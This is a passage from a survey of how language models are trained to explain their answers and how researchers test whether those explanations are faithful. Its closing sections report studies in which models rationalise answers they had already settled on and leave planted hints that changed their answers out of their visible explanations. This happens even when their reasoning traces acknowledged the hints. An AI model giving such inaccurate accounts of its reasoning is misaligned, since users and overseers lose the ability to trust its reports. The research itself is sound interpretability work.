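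Their main advice is to collect explanations in two stages, with a second group editing what the first group wrote. They also recommend several explanations for each item, published instructions, and a trial run to see how people naturally explain the task. The trial matters because people may repeat a form because it suits the task, not because they are lazy. Even after the clean-up, e-SNLI largely follows 28 patterns such as "X is another form of Y", which is a good way to explain an entailment.

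They also want more annotators, and cite Camburu and colleagues' average of 860 explanations per worker for e-SNLI. That figure must be a mistake, since 6,325 workers at that rate would have written more than five million explanations, about nine times as many as the corpus contains. But the risk they describe is real, as the rivers and valleys show.

All this would produce better accounts of why an answer is right, and would work best for tasks that people already do well. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) notes that nobody needs a machine to answer commonsense questions. For tasks where a prediction might be useful, such as detecting lies or judging whether someone will reoffend, Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that people would struggle to explain the answers even after intensive training.

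### Scoring by resemblance

Researchers also use these corpora to grade the explanations that models write. The easiest way is to measure how closely a generated explanation resembles a human one. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts how many words and short runs of words in a generated text also appear in one or more human reference texts, and deducts points if the text is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100.

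Camburu and colleagues could check whether this works because they had collected three human explanations for each test pair. The third explanation got a BLEU score of 22.51 against the other two, and one of their networks got 22.40 against the same two. By this measure, the network explained about as well as a person. But when the researchers read the network's explanations for 80 pairs it had labelled correctly, they judged only about a third of the explanations correct.

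*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) points out that an inference problem constrains its explanation much less than a source sentence constrains its translation. The longest human explanation for an e-SNLI pair is on average twice as long as the shortest. BLEU therefore gives low scores to good explanations that use different words from the reference. It can also score bad explanations too high, since "a woman is a person" and "a person is a woman" contain the same words but only the first is true.

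When the reference explanations are bad, a high score can be a warning sign. Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for some CoS-E questions and scored 0.51 against the corpus, while their largest model scored 5.17. They concluded that the model had probably learned the corpus's quirks, not that its explanations were better than theirs.

Despite these results, researchers still score model explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. *LiTEx* (2025) uses BLEU and similar measures to compare explanations by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 with human ones. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) includes a five-point score for "human-likeness", which is lower for explanations with machine habits such as wordiness. A model could improve its human-likeness score without describing itself any more accurately.

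### Asking people

The usual alternative to BLEU is to show people the input, label and explanation, and ask whether the explanation supports the label. This catches faults that BLEU misses. Narang and colleagues took 100 explanations from each corpus and had five people rate each one. Most of the raters approved 78 of the explanations from e-SNLI but only 16 of those from CoS-E.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues used ratings to compare crowd workers with GPT-3. Three raters at a time saw an item with its correct label and two explanations, and chose the better one. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 with examples from the corpora, it beat the crowd workers only on CoS-E. They then wrote better examples for the prompt themselves, with these results for 250 items from each corpus:

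| Corpus | Preferred the crowd worker's | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

A general-purpose model given a handful of good examples thus did about as well as the people whose explanations were meant to train it. But the raters often disagreed, and it isn't clear what they were rewarding. In a second study, their judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable correlated most strongly with its grammar (0.31), less with its factual accuracy (0.17), and hardly at all with whether it contained information new to them (0.05).

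More recent comparisons also tend to favour the models on some qualities. Raters in *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which deals with unusual outcomes in images, gave model-written explanations 3.46 out of 5 for specificity and human ones 2.29, although the human ones were more varied. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), six people rated explanations of whether rumours were true. They found the model's explanations more persuasive than the experts' (4.12 to 3.67) but about equally sound (3.67 to 3.63). With only ten rumours, this is at most a hint of a gap between persuasiveness and soundness, but such a gap would be worrying.

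Raters given clearer criteria still rate the same thing. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) built a marking scheme like those teachers use for essays, along with a dataset of 26,000 explanations by people and six language models. The models' poor explanations failed mostly because they were long-winded. The scheme doesn't assess whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings, because it has to apply to human writers too.

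Researchers can separately measure how useful an explanation is to another model. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put explanations into prompts as worked examples and checked whether models then answered new questions more accurately. Explanations written by a language model often helped about as much as human ones. The worked examples were questions that the tested model had got wrong. When the researchers asked it to explain the correct answers, those explanations helped more on average than its explanations of the answers it had given.

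Approval ratings measure plausibility directly, and BLEU measures it indirectly, through resemblance to what people write. Neither score would change if a model that worked in a completely different way produced the same label and explanation. The GPT-3 comparison is a clear example, because the researchers supplied the correct label and asked only for the reason. GPT-3's explanations remained competitive with the human ones even on items it had answered incorrectly, so raters were approving its reasons for answers it had not given.

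## How is a model trained to give an answer and a reason together?

A corpus such as e-SNLI supplies an input x, its correct answer y and a person's explanation e. A model trained on all three has to produce both an answer and an explanation for each new input, and its builders have to decide which comes first. An answer-first model produces a particular pair with probability

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y)

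and an explanation-first model with probability

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(y | x, e)

Both splits are mathematically valid for any pair, but they describe different orders of writing. An answer-first model chooses y and then writes e to go with it. The factor p(e | x, y) has a value for every possible y, so if someone replaces the model's "contradiction" with "entailment", it can write a reason for "entailment" just as readily. An explanation-first model writes e before y, so the answer can depend on the explanation. However, p(y | x, e) also contains x, so the model may ignore the explanation and answer from the input.

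Builders also choose whether to feed the explanation into the part of the system that answers, or only train the system to write it as an extra output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They also distinguish systems by whether the explanation takes the answer into account, which gives four designs. The researchers built all four from T5, a sequence-to-sequence model from Google, and none changed answer accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

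### What the loss measures

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. When one network learns both outputs, the usual loss is a weighted sum:

L = αL(label) + (1 − α)L(explanation)

L(label) is −log p(y | x), which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. L(explanation) is the sum of −log p(eᵢ | x, y, e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁) over the words of the human explanation. With natural logarithms, a word adds 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. Camburu and colleagues introduced the weight α because an explanation has many words and a label has only one, so the explanation's loss would otherwise dominate. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the most accurate labels.

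This loss reaches zero only if the network assigns probability 1 to the correct label and to the exact explanation the worker wrote. Neither term in the loss compares the generated explanation with what caused the network to output its label.

The loss can even penalize an accurate explanation. If a network labels the stick pair "contradiction" only because of the word "empty-handed", giving probability to a sentence that says so leaves less for the worker's sentence about hands, which raises the loss.

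During training, the explanation part of the answer-first e-SNLI network receives the correct label. After training, it receives the label the network predicts. It is therefore trained to explain the correct answer even when the network would have predicted a different one. Hase and colleagues point out a related problem with scoring explanations by their resemblance to human ones. If the correct label is A and the model answers B, an explanation of A will score better, even though it doesn't explain the model's answer.

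The two outputs share most of the network's weights, but the training loss doesn't require the network to use the same information for both. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, warn that a large enough network could learn to label and to imitate human explanations equally well without using any of the same information for both. In their tests, they found signs that T5 does use common information.

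### The first e-SNLI models

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues built one network that answered first and another that explained first. The answer-first network turned the two sentences into lists of numbers, combined them, and passed the result to a classifier that chose the label. A second component, given the same numbers and the label as its first word, wrote the explanation.

The explanation-first order used two separate networks. The first took the sentences as input and generated an explanation. The second received only that explanation and predicted the label, so it computed p(y | e) rather than p(y | x, e). Another version added attention, a mechanism that lets a network use individual words of the input as it generates text.

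| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – |
| Answer-first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation-first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation-first with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the answer-first network, they counted only the 80 pairs it labelled correctly, since an explanation of a wrong label could hardly be right.

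The answer-first network lost almost no accuracy by learning to explain, while writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by about two points. The gain of about 30 points in correct explanations is not all due to writing the explanation first. Attention alone accounts for about 14 of those points, and the researchers had tuned the answer-first network for its labels and the others only for their explanations.

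On e-SNLI, a model can choose a label from the explanation alone, without the original sentences, because the explanations nearly always reveal the label. A network given only the human-written explanations got 96.83% of labels right. Explanations in general don't reveal the label this reliably. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park."

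Camburu and colleagues concluded that when the explanation-first system gets a label right, one can be more confident that it does so for the right reasons. This is partly right, because the second network saw only the explanation, so the explanation did cause the label. But Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that such explanations still resemble ones written after the fact. To write the explanation of the correct label, the first network must already have worked out which label that is. Since people explain the three labels in recognisably different forms, the second network only has to recognise the form. For example, a sentence of the form "X does not imply Y" would signal "neutral" whatever X and Y were. On this account, the first network determines the label, and the explanation conveys that label without describing how the network reached it.

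The 96.83% accuracy shows that this could happen, but not that it did, because the second network might have used the content, the form or both.

### CAGE: explain, then answer with the question in view

Rajani and colleagues built a two-phase system called Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE). In the first phase, GPT, an early OpenAI language model, receives a question, its answer options and the words "commonsense says", and learns to generate the explanation a worker wrote. In the second, BERT, a Google model often used for classification, receives the question as well as GPT's explanation, along with one answer option at a time, and scores each option.

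On the original version of CommonsenseQA, which has three options per question, CAGE answered 64.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier system. On a harder version with five options, it got 55.7%, slightly below the 56.7% that BERT got without explanations. BERT did best on that version, at 58.2%, when it was trained with human explanations but tested without them.

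The explanations did affect the answers. When the researchers replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. But BERT did not always follow the explanations. For a question about where to keep spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", and BERT chose a different option. A user would see one answer beside an argument for another, and could easily notice the mismatch. But if BERT reached its answer from the question alone and the explanation happened to agree, the user could not tell from reading the explanation that BERT had not used it.

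Rajani and colleagues also tried the answer-first order, giving GPT the answer followed by "because". They called this "rationalization" and the explanation-first order "reasoning". The two orders often produced the same sentence, or the same words in a different order, and people who saw only the explanation guessed the model's answer 42% of the time in both cases. So readers may not be able to tell from an explanation whether it was written before or after the answer.

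Training partly determines how much a model's answer depends on the explanation. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the CAGE design with ECQA, the improved explanations for CommonsenseQA. A classifier trained on human explanations got 94.5% of questions right when tested with human explanations. With model-written ones it got 25.3%, which is close to guessing and worse than the 33.8% of a classifier that never saw explanations. It had learned to rely on explanations written by people who knew the answer. After further training on model-written explanations, it reached 46.0%, which suggests that it had learned which parts of them to use.

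Kunz and colleagues also compared explanations from two generators. Raters judged 28.5% of one generator's ECQA explanations and 10.7% of the other's to be valid reasoning, but the classifier did about equally well with each. Whether people find an explanation valid may therefore matter little for improving a model's accuracy.

### NILE: an explanation for every answer

Kumar and Talukdar's alternative, NILE, relies on a network's ability to write a reason for any label. It has three generators, each trained only on human explanations of one label (entailment, contradiction or neutral). For every pair of sentences, each generator writes an explanation for its own label, so none has to predict the correct label first. A scoring network then compares the three explanations and picks a label.

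The winning explanation is meant to be the reason for the answer. Researchers call designs like this "faithful by construction", meaning that the system's structure is supposed to guarantee that the explanation is accurate, without relying on a later test. In one version, a poor argument for one label also counts in favour of another. For example, if the best argument for entailment is "A dog is a cat", that is evidence of contradiction.

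When the scorer received only the explanations, the system labelled between 84% and 88% of test pairs correctly, depending on how it combined them. A comparison model that took the sentences directly as input got 91.5%. Kumar and Talukdar recovered most of the difference by giving the scorer the sentences too, but this weakened the guarantee, because the scorer could now detect from an explanation's form that it was an entailment argument, then check for entailment using only the sentences and not the explanation's content.

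They tested for this by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label, taken from another pair. Sentences about a truck might be given an entailment argument about dogs, for example. If the scorer depends on the explanation's content, accuracy should drop sharply. In one version it fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The researchers then trained the scorer to prefer the right explanation over random ones of the same type, and the same swap lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, roughly chance.

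The first version fed its explanations to the scorer, but the answers barely depended on their content, so this structure does not guarantee that an explanation affects the answer. Kumar and Talukdar accept that the repaired version may have learned other shortcuts, and they regard the main advantage of their design as making such shortcuts easy to test for. Even with a perfect result, the system would not explain why the scorer chose one explanation over the other two.

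Wiegreffe and colleagues question whether a guarantee of this kind suits reasoning tasks. If the answering network receives only the explanation, the explanation has to contain everything relevant, and good human explanations don't. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense beside a question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. Without the question, the network has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from that sentence alone. Adding the question to the input raised accuracy by 5.6 points on one version of CoS-E and 12.2 on the other. It added only about one point on e-SNLI, whose workers were told to write self-contained explanations.

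### WT5 and the single sequence

The recipe that Narang and colleagues published in 2020 is much simpler. They started with T5, which Google had already trained on a large collection of web text, and changed only the text going in and out. To classify a film review, T5 normally receives the word "sentiment:" and the review, and writes the label. WT5, short for "Why, T5?", receives

explain sentiment: [the review that complains about the acting]

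and learns to write

negative explanation: the acting was terrible

If the word "explain" is missing from the input, the model learns to write only the answer, such as "negative". The same training run can therefore mix examples with and without explanations.

This is the answer-first order, with the label and explanation in one sequence. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, −log p(y | x) plus the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the explanation's tokens. This is the weighted loss with equal weights, and it still has no term for what caused the label.

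Narang and colleagues tested the largest version, with about 11 billion weights, on four datasets. In Movie Reviews and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension set, the explanations are passages copied from the input. Raters judged 100 explanations of each kind:

| Dataset | Score for answers | WT5 explanations approved | Human explanations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3 | 90 | 78 |
| CoS-E | 82.7 | 30 | 16 |
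| Movie Reviews | 99.0 | 94 | 99 |
| MultiRC | 86.6 | 50 | 51 |

The researchers took these results to suggest that WT5 was at or above human level at both classifying and explaining. But its explanations beat people's only on the two corpora where hurried crowd workers wrote free text, and on one of these, CoS-E, 70 of WT5's 100 explanations still failed. A network trained on thousands of uneven explanations probably learns what they have in common and leaves out many of the individual mistakes. That would make its explanations more acceptable to raters without making them any more accurate about the network.

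Narang and colleagues also trained WT5 with all the labels but only 100 of the explanations. On CoS-E, neither the accuracy nor the explanations got noticeably worse. On e-SNLI, accuracy held steady and the explanations became less like the human ones, but they still scored higher than those of the best earlier system. But WT5 almost completely failed to learn to copy passages from 100 examples.

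A hundred sentences by crowd workers can show a network what form an explanation should take, but could hardly teach it to observe its own workings. Most of the ability to explain must have come from the web text T5 had already been trained on, which is full of people giving reasons. Accuracy also stayed the same when the explanations were removed, which suggests that WT5 learned to answer mostly without relying on them.

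WT5 could also explain its answers on datasets that had no explanations. Narang and colleagues trained it on e-SNLI with explanations and on MNLI, a more varied inference dataset, with labels only. Raters approved 82% of its explanations for MNLI. In one pair, the premise was that a man passed instructions to pilots, and the hypothesis was that the instructions were about how to engage. WT5 answered "neutral" and gave the explanation that the instructions could be about anything. In a similar transfer from Movie Reviews to reviews on the website IMDb, raters approved 94% of the explanations.

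Transfer from e-SNLI to CommonsenseQA, a different task, was less reliable. The researchers had to relabel the questions as inference problems before it worked. One example they selected asks where to obtain a bass fiddle. WT5 answered "music store" and explained that a bass fiddle is an instrument, which is relevant but omits that music stores sell instruments.

Transfer is useful to a developer who can't afford a new corpus, but it further weakens the link between the explanation and the answer. WT5 learned to label MNLI examples from MNLI's labels and learned to explain from what workers had written about photo captions, so no training example paired an MNLI label with a reason for it.

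In their conclusion, Narang and colleagues call the gain in interpretability "surface-level" and accept that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". They compare the model to people, who they say are also black boxes that others ask for explanations.

### From training sets to prompts

WT5 needed a training run for each set of tasks. Models have since changed in stages, and users can now get an explanation by asking for one.

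Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, cut the training set to 48 examples. Their models wrote an answer, the word "because" and an explanation. With so few examples, the wording of the input mattered a lot. Putting "premise:" and "hypothesis:" in front of the two e-SNLI sentences raised one model's accuracy from 40.7% to 75.0%. Larger models also explained better. Raters scored how well each explanation justified its answer, from 0 to 100. Across four tasks, GPT-3's explanations averaged 51 and human explanations averaged 76.

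In few-shot prompting, developers put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of training the model further, and the model continues the pattern. It gives the answer and explanation in the same order as the examples, and the better order depends on the task. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), answer-first prompts worked better on e-SNLI. For school mathematics problems, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports large benefits from writing the steps first. With the steps after the answer, the model did about as well as with no steps. This difference makes sense if a model can use a written intermediate result in its next calculation, since judging two short sentences, as in e-SNLI, involves few intermediate results.

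Later models don't need examples either. Developers train them to follow instructions in general, so a user can ask "why?" about almost anything. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka note in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) that users can also choose the style of the explanation. If δ stands for the request, the answer-first formula becomes p(y | x, δ) × p(e | x, δ, y).

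The δ in the first factor can, surprisingly, improve accuracy. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state their answer immediately and then justify it. Compared with asking for the answer alone, this improved accuracy in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The average relative gain of 15.57% is less impressive than it sounds because some scores started very low. For example, a rise from 1.44% to 2.88% on a mathematics contest counts as a doubling. But other gains were substantial, such as a 70-billion-weight Llama model's rise from 19.78% to 28.73% on an easier contest.

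Merely asking the model for an explanation changed its answers. The explanation itself can't have caused these gains, since it comes after the answer, and a program can even stop the model before it writes one.

Herrewijnen and colleagues see this kind of influence as a reason to doubt self-explanations, because asking a model for an explanation may change the decision being explained. The objection is strongest when someone uses the explanation to understand how the model behaves when it isn't asked for one. The explanation could still be accurate about the answer that came with it.

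Models are still trained on labels and explanations together, but other models now often write the explanations. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) had three language models rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness and explain their ratings. They then trained a smaller model on the results. It predicted the ratings better when it learned the explanations too, in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. Replacing the explanations with some kinds of random word sequence, drawn from the same vocabulary, also helped. An explanation can therefore help in training without being true of the model or the subject, or even making sense.

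### What has changed and what hasn't

The newest systems, often called reasoning models, combine both orders. They write a long trace r, then the answer, then usually a shorter explanation for the user:

p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) × p(e | x, r, y)

Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so the trace has a purpose beyond resembling what a person would write. It can contain calculations that the answer depends on, whereas WT5's explanations could not affect its answers.

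Writing the reasoning before the answer still does not guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. A reward for correct answers favours traces that lead to them, whether or not those traces mention everything that mattered. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning written before an answer need not have caused it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that on its tasks, models often settle on the answer before they write the reasoning. The model writes the explanation for the user after the reasoning, when it already has the answer, as WT5 did.

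Even without a guarantee, these explanations can still be evidence about a model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), each tested model's explanations helped other models predict its answers. The conclusion was the same for reasoning traces and for explanations written for users.

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a language model has no access to the processes that generate its outputs. This is probably too strong. The same network writes both the answer and the explanation, and as it writes later words it can use intermediate results it computed for earlier ones, so it may have some information about how it reached its answer. But imitating human explanations does not train it to use that information. A model that explains 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, for example, has learned to give the explanation a person would give. Changing what it learns requires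 a different training target, which Doi and colleagues and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) try to provide.

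## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

Lindsey and colleagues could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36 + 59 was mostly wrong because they had traced how the model did the sum. Tracing is slow and often fails. For almost any other answer, nobody knows how the model produced it, so nobody can compare the explanation with what the model did.

People can't reliably judge whether an explanation is true of the model because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they change the input or disturb the network, and check whether the answer and the explanation respond as they would if the explanation were true.

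### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these experiments, which they set out without endorsing:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of similar decisions should therefore be similar.
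- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation calls important should therefore change the answer.

None of these is strictly true. A schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku both get 95 for 36 + 59, but by different methods. Words don't contribute independently, since "not" reverses the effect of "good" in "not good".

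Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for large language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also still predict a text's sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses one. Researchers can deal with the first problem by switching off random sampling or repeating the test. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, if an explanation credits a word and the answer stays the same without that word, that is evidence against the explanation, so the sentiment example is less of a problem than it looks.

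One counterexample can show that a method is sometimes unfaithful, but proving that it is always faithful could require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by degree and suggest measuring it separately for different tasks and kinds of input.

Most of the tests date from 2019 to 2023. Their original results are outdated because they come from models far weaker than today's, but researchers still use the designs.

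### Searching for contradictions

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tried to make a model produce contradictory explanations. They used the explanation-first e-SNLI network with attention, and trained a second network to take a premise and an explanation and generate a hypothesis that might have led to that explanation.

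They then turned each of the first network's explanations into its opposite, either by deleting "not" or by moving the content into another label's template, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The backward network generated a hypothesis that might produce this opposite, and the researchers gave that hypothesis to the first network with the original premise. They counted a contradiction only if the first network generated the opposite word for word.

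Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the researchers used a systematic search to find 1,044 contradictions, 540 of them distinct. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.51% of the test set. For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the network explained one label with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". The researchers found no contradictions when they searched by hand, so a model can seem consistent in a manual search even when a systematic one would find contradictions.

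A contradiction between explanations shows that something is wrong, but not whether the explanations are unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that says a picture contains an animal "because there is a dog in the image", then says it can't see a husky "because there is no dog in the image". If the model detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other, both explanations are faithful and the fault is in its image recognition. The explanation in the snowboarding case could also be faithful. That network chose its label from the explanation alone, so it may really have answered "contradiction" because of the false claim about snowboarding.

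Newer models also write explanations of their own state, such as "I'm uncertain". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) proposes adding a message that sounds meaningful but is irrelevant to the task, such as "calibration complete", and checking whether the model's statement changes. In its experiments, such statements changed even though the model's functional state had not. Passing this test would be necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

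### Noise and shared words

If a model's answer and explanation depend on the same information, the same disturbances should affect both. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on a T5 network that writes both. T5 converts each input token into a list of numbers, and the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to those numbers.

For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, T5 kept answering "have fun", with a reasonable explanation, up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, it no longer gave that answer, and its explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". The pattern was similar across the datasets. This is fairly weak evidence that the answer and explanation are linked, because enough noise to make the input unreadable would ruin both outputs even if they were unrelated.

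Their other test is more informative. They measured how strongly each input token affected the label by calculating how much the label's score would change with a tiny change in that token. Then they hid the most influential 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens and retrained the network. This made its explanations worse than hiding the same number of tokens at random did. Hiding the tokens that most affected the explanation likewise made the labels worse. So the label and the explanation depended on some of the same tokens, although this doesn't show that the explanation described how the network used them.

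*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduces a finer version called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which estimate a token's contribution by adding it to many subsets of the other tokens and averaging the effect on the output. CC-SHAP calculates each token's share of the contributions to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two lists by cosine similarity. The score is 1 if the proportions match and falls as they diverge, to a minimum of −1.

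Take the pair in which a dog is carrying something in the snow and the hypothesis is that it is asleep. Suppose "asleep", "carrying" and "snow" contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the label, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the explanation. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 0.17 / 0.66, or about 0.26. The low score would show that the network labelled the pair mostly from "asleep" but explained it mostly from "carrying".

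*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, by Admoni, Amir and colleagues, later introduced a large benchmark for such comparisons. It reports that the features driving an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasises.

### Inserting words

A more direct approach is to edit the input so that the model's answer changes, then check whether the explanation mentions the edit. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did this by inserting words in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". T5's answer was "neutral", and its explanation was that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the answer changed to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the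 word that had changed the answer.

For each input, they tried four insertions at each of four positions, once with random adjectives and adverbs and once with words proposed by a network trained for the purpose. They tested the four designs that Hase and colleagues had distinguished. The share of inputs for which they found an insertion that influenced the prediction but went unmentioned in the explanation varied by design. It reached 37.04% on e-SNLI, 51.90% on ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that defies common sense, and 59.04% on CoS-E. No design, including the explanation-first one, was consistently more faithful than the others.

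These figures give the share of inputs for which the search found at least one such insertion, so the 59% for CoS-E is not the share of explanations that were unfaithful. A longer search could find more such inputs. An insertion may also make the network rely on different words that were already there, and the explanation might then correctly mention those words instead. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare, but did not test it.

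They also turned explanations into new inputs, on the principle that a model's stated reason should lead it to the same answer. In one pair, people stand talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. T5 answered "neutral", explaining that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment". This test found fewer than 10% of explanations unfaithful on e-SNLI, but up to 40.3% on ComVE. On e-SNLI, the test relied on the corpus's templates, and even with those the researchers could construct new inputs for fewer than half of the pairs.

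### Phi-CCT: a score that punishes mentioning everything

The insertion test has a loophole. A model that repeats its whole input in every explanation will always mention the inserted word, so it will always pass, even though its explanations don't show which words mattered.

Noah Siegel and co-workers closed this loophole in 2024 with the Correlational Counterfactual Test, which checks whether explanations mention words more often when those words shift the model's probabilities more. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a simpler version, Phi-CCT, that needs only the model's text. It is the correlation, across edits, between whether an edit changed the answer and whether the explanation written after the edit mentions it.

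Suppose someone makes 100 edits, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit changed the answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Edit did not change the answer | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The correlation is

φ = (20 × 50 − 10 × 20) / √(30 × 70 × 40 × 60) = 800 / 2,245 ≈ 0.36

on a scale from −1 to 1. The explanations mention 67% of the edits that mattered and 29% of those that didn't, so they carry some information about the model. The older test looks only at the top row, and would report the 67%.

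If the model mentions every edit, the top row becomes 30 and 0 and the bottom row 70 and 0. The older test gives this a perfect 100%, but the numerator of the Phi-CCT fraction is 30 × 0 − 0 × 70 = 0. The denominator is also zero, so the correlation is strictly undefined. The model gets no credit, because mentioning every edit doesn't distinguish the ones that mattered. Mentioning a random half of the edits doesn't help either, since 15 × 35 − 15 × 35 is also zero. A model can score above zero only by mentioning influential edits more often than others.

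Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models from eight families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion weights, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Larger models scored higher. Models trained to follow instructions did not clearly beat models that only imitated human explanations, and many of the differences were due to the length of the explanations. Longer explanations mention more of both the words that mattered and the words that didn't.

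The score relies on string matching to decide whether an explanation mentions a word, so it misses synonyms and counts "the colour blue is irrelevant" as a mention of "blue". It can also miss a reason the model uses if the input already contains another sufficient reason for the answer, because adding the second may change nothing.

Siegel and colleagues raise a more fundamental doubt about their own result. When a task has one natural solution, a capable model will probably find it, and a model trained on human writing will probably also describe it. Its explanations would then be faithful because the plausible explanation happens to be the true one, even if the model isn't reporting on itself. This could account for the higher scores of larger models, and those scores would then give no assurance that explanations are faithful when a model reaches its answer in a way people would not expect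 or approve of. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing models on tasks with several plausible solutions, or tasks where the best score requires using information the model has been told to ignore.

### Planting hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had already tested a more worrying influence than an adjective like "blue", by planting hints that pointed to a particular answer. An explanation fails this test if it omits a hint that changed the answer. In a simplified illustration by Parcalabescu and Frank, a model correctly works out that 3! is 6. When the prompt also includes a hint that the answer is 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3 without mentioning the hint. Another version of the test uses worked examples in which the correct option is always A.

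According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues' results imply that written reasoning is sometimes a rationalization of an answer already determined. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the models may not have recognised the hints, in which case nobody should expect the models to mention them. This may explain why an explanation fails, but the explanation still gives the reader the wrong reason for the model's answer.

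Chen, Benton and others studied the question in newer systems in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). With these models, researchers can also check the reasoning traces to see whether the models registered the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which open-weight reasoning models had acknowledged a planted hint in their traces. Their visible answers still omitted 72.2% of "consistency" hints, 62.7% of "unethical" hints and 38.7% of "sycophancy" hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with its user. The rates varied widely between models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 omitted 80 of the 82 sycophancy hints its traces had acknowledged.

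Parcalabescu and Frank's objection doesn't apply to these cases, since the traces mention the hints. A reader could learn about the hints' influence from the trace, but not from the answer alone.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

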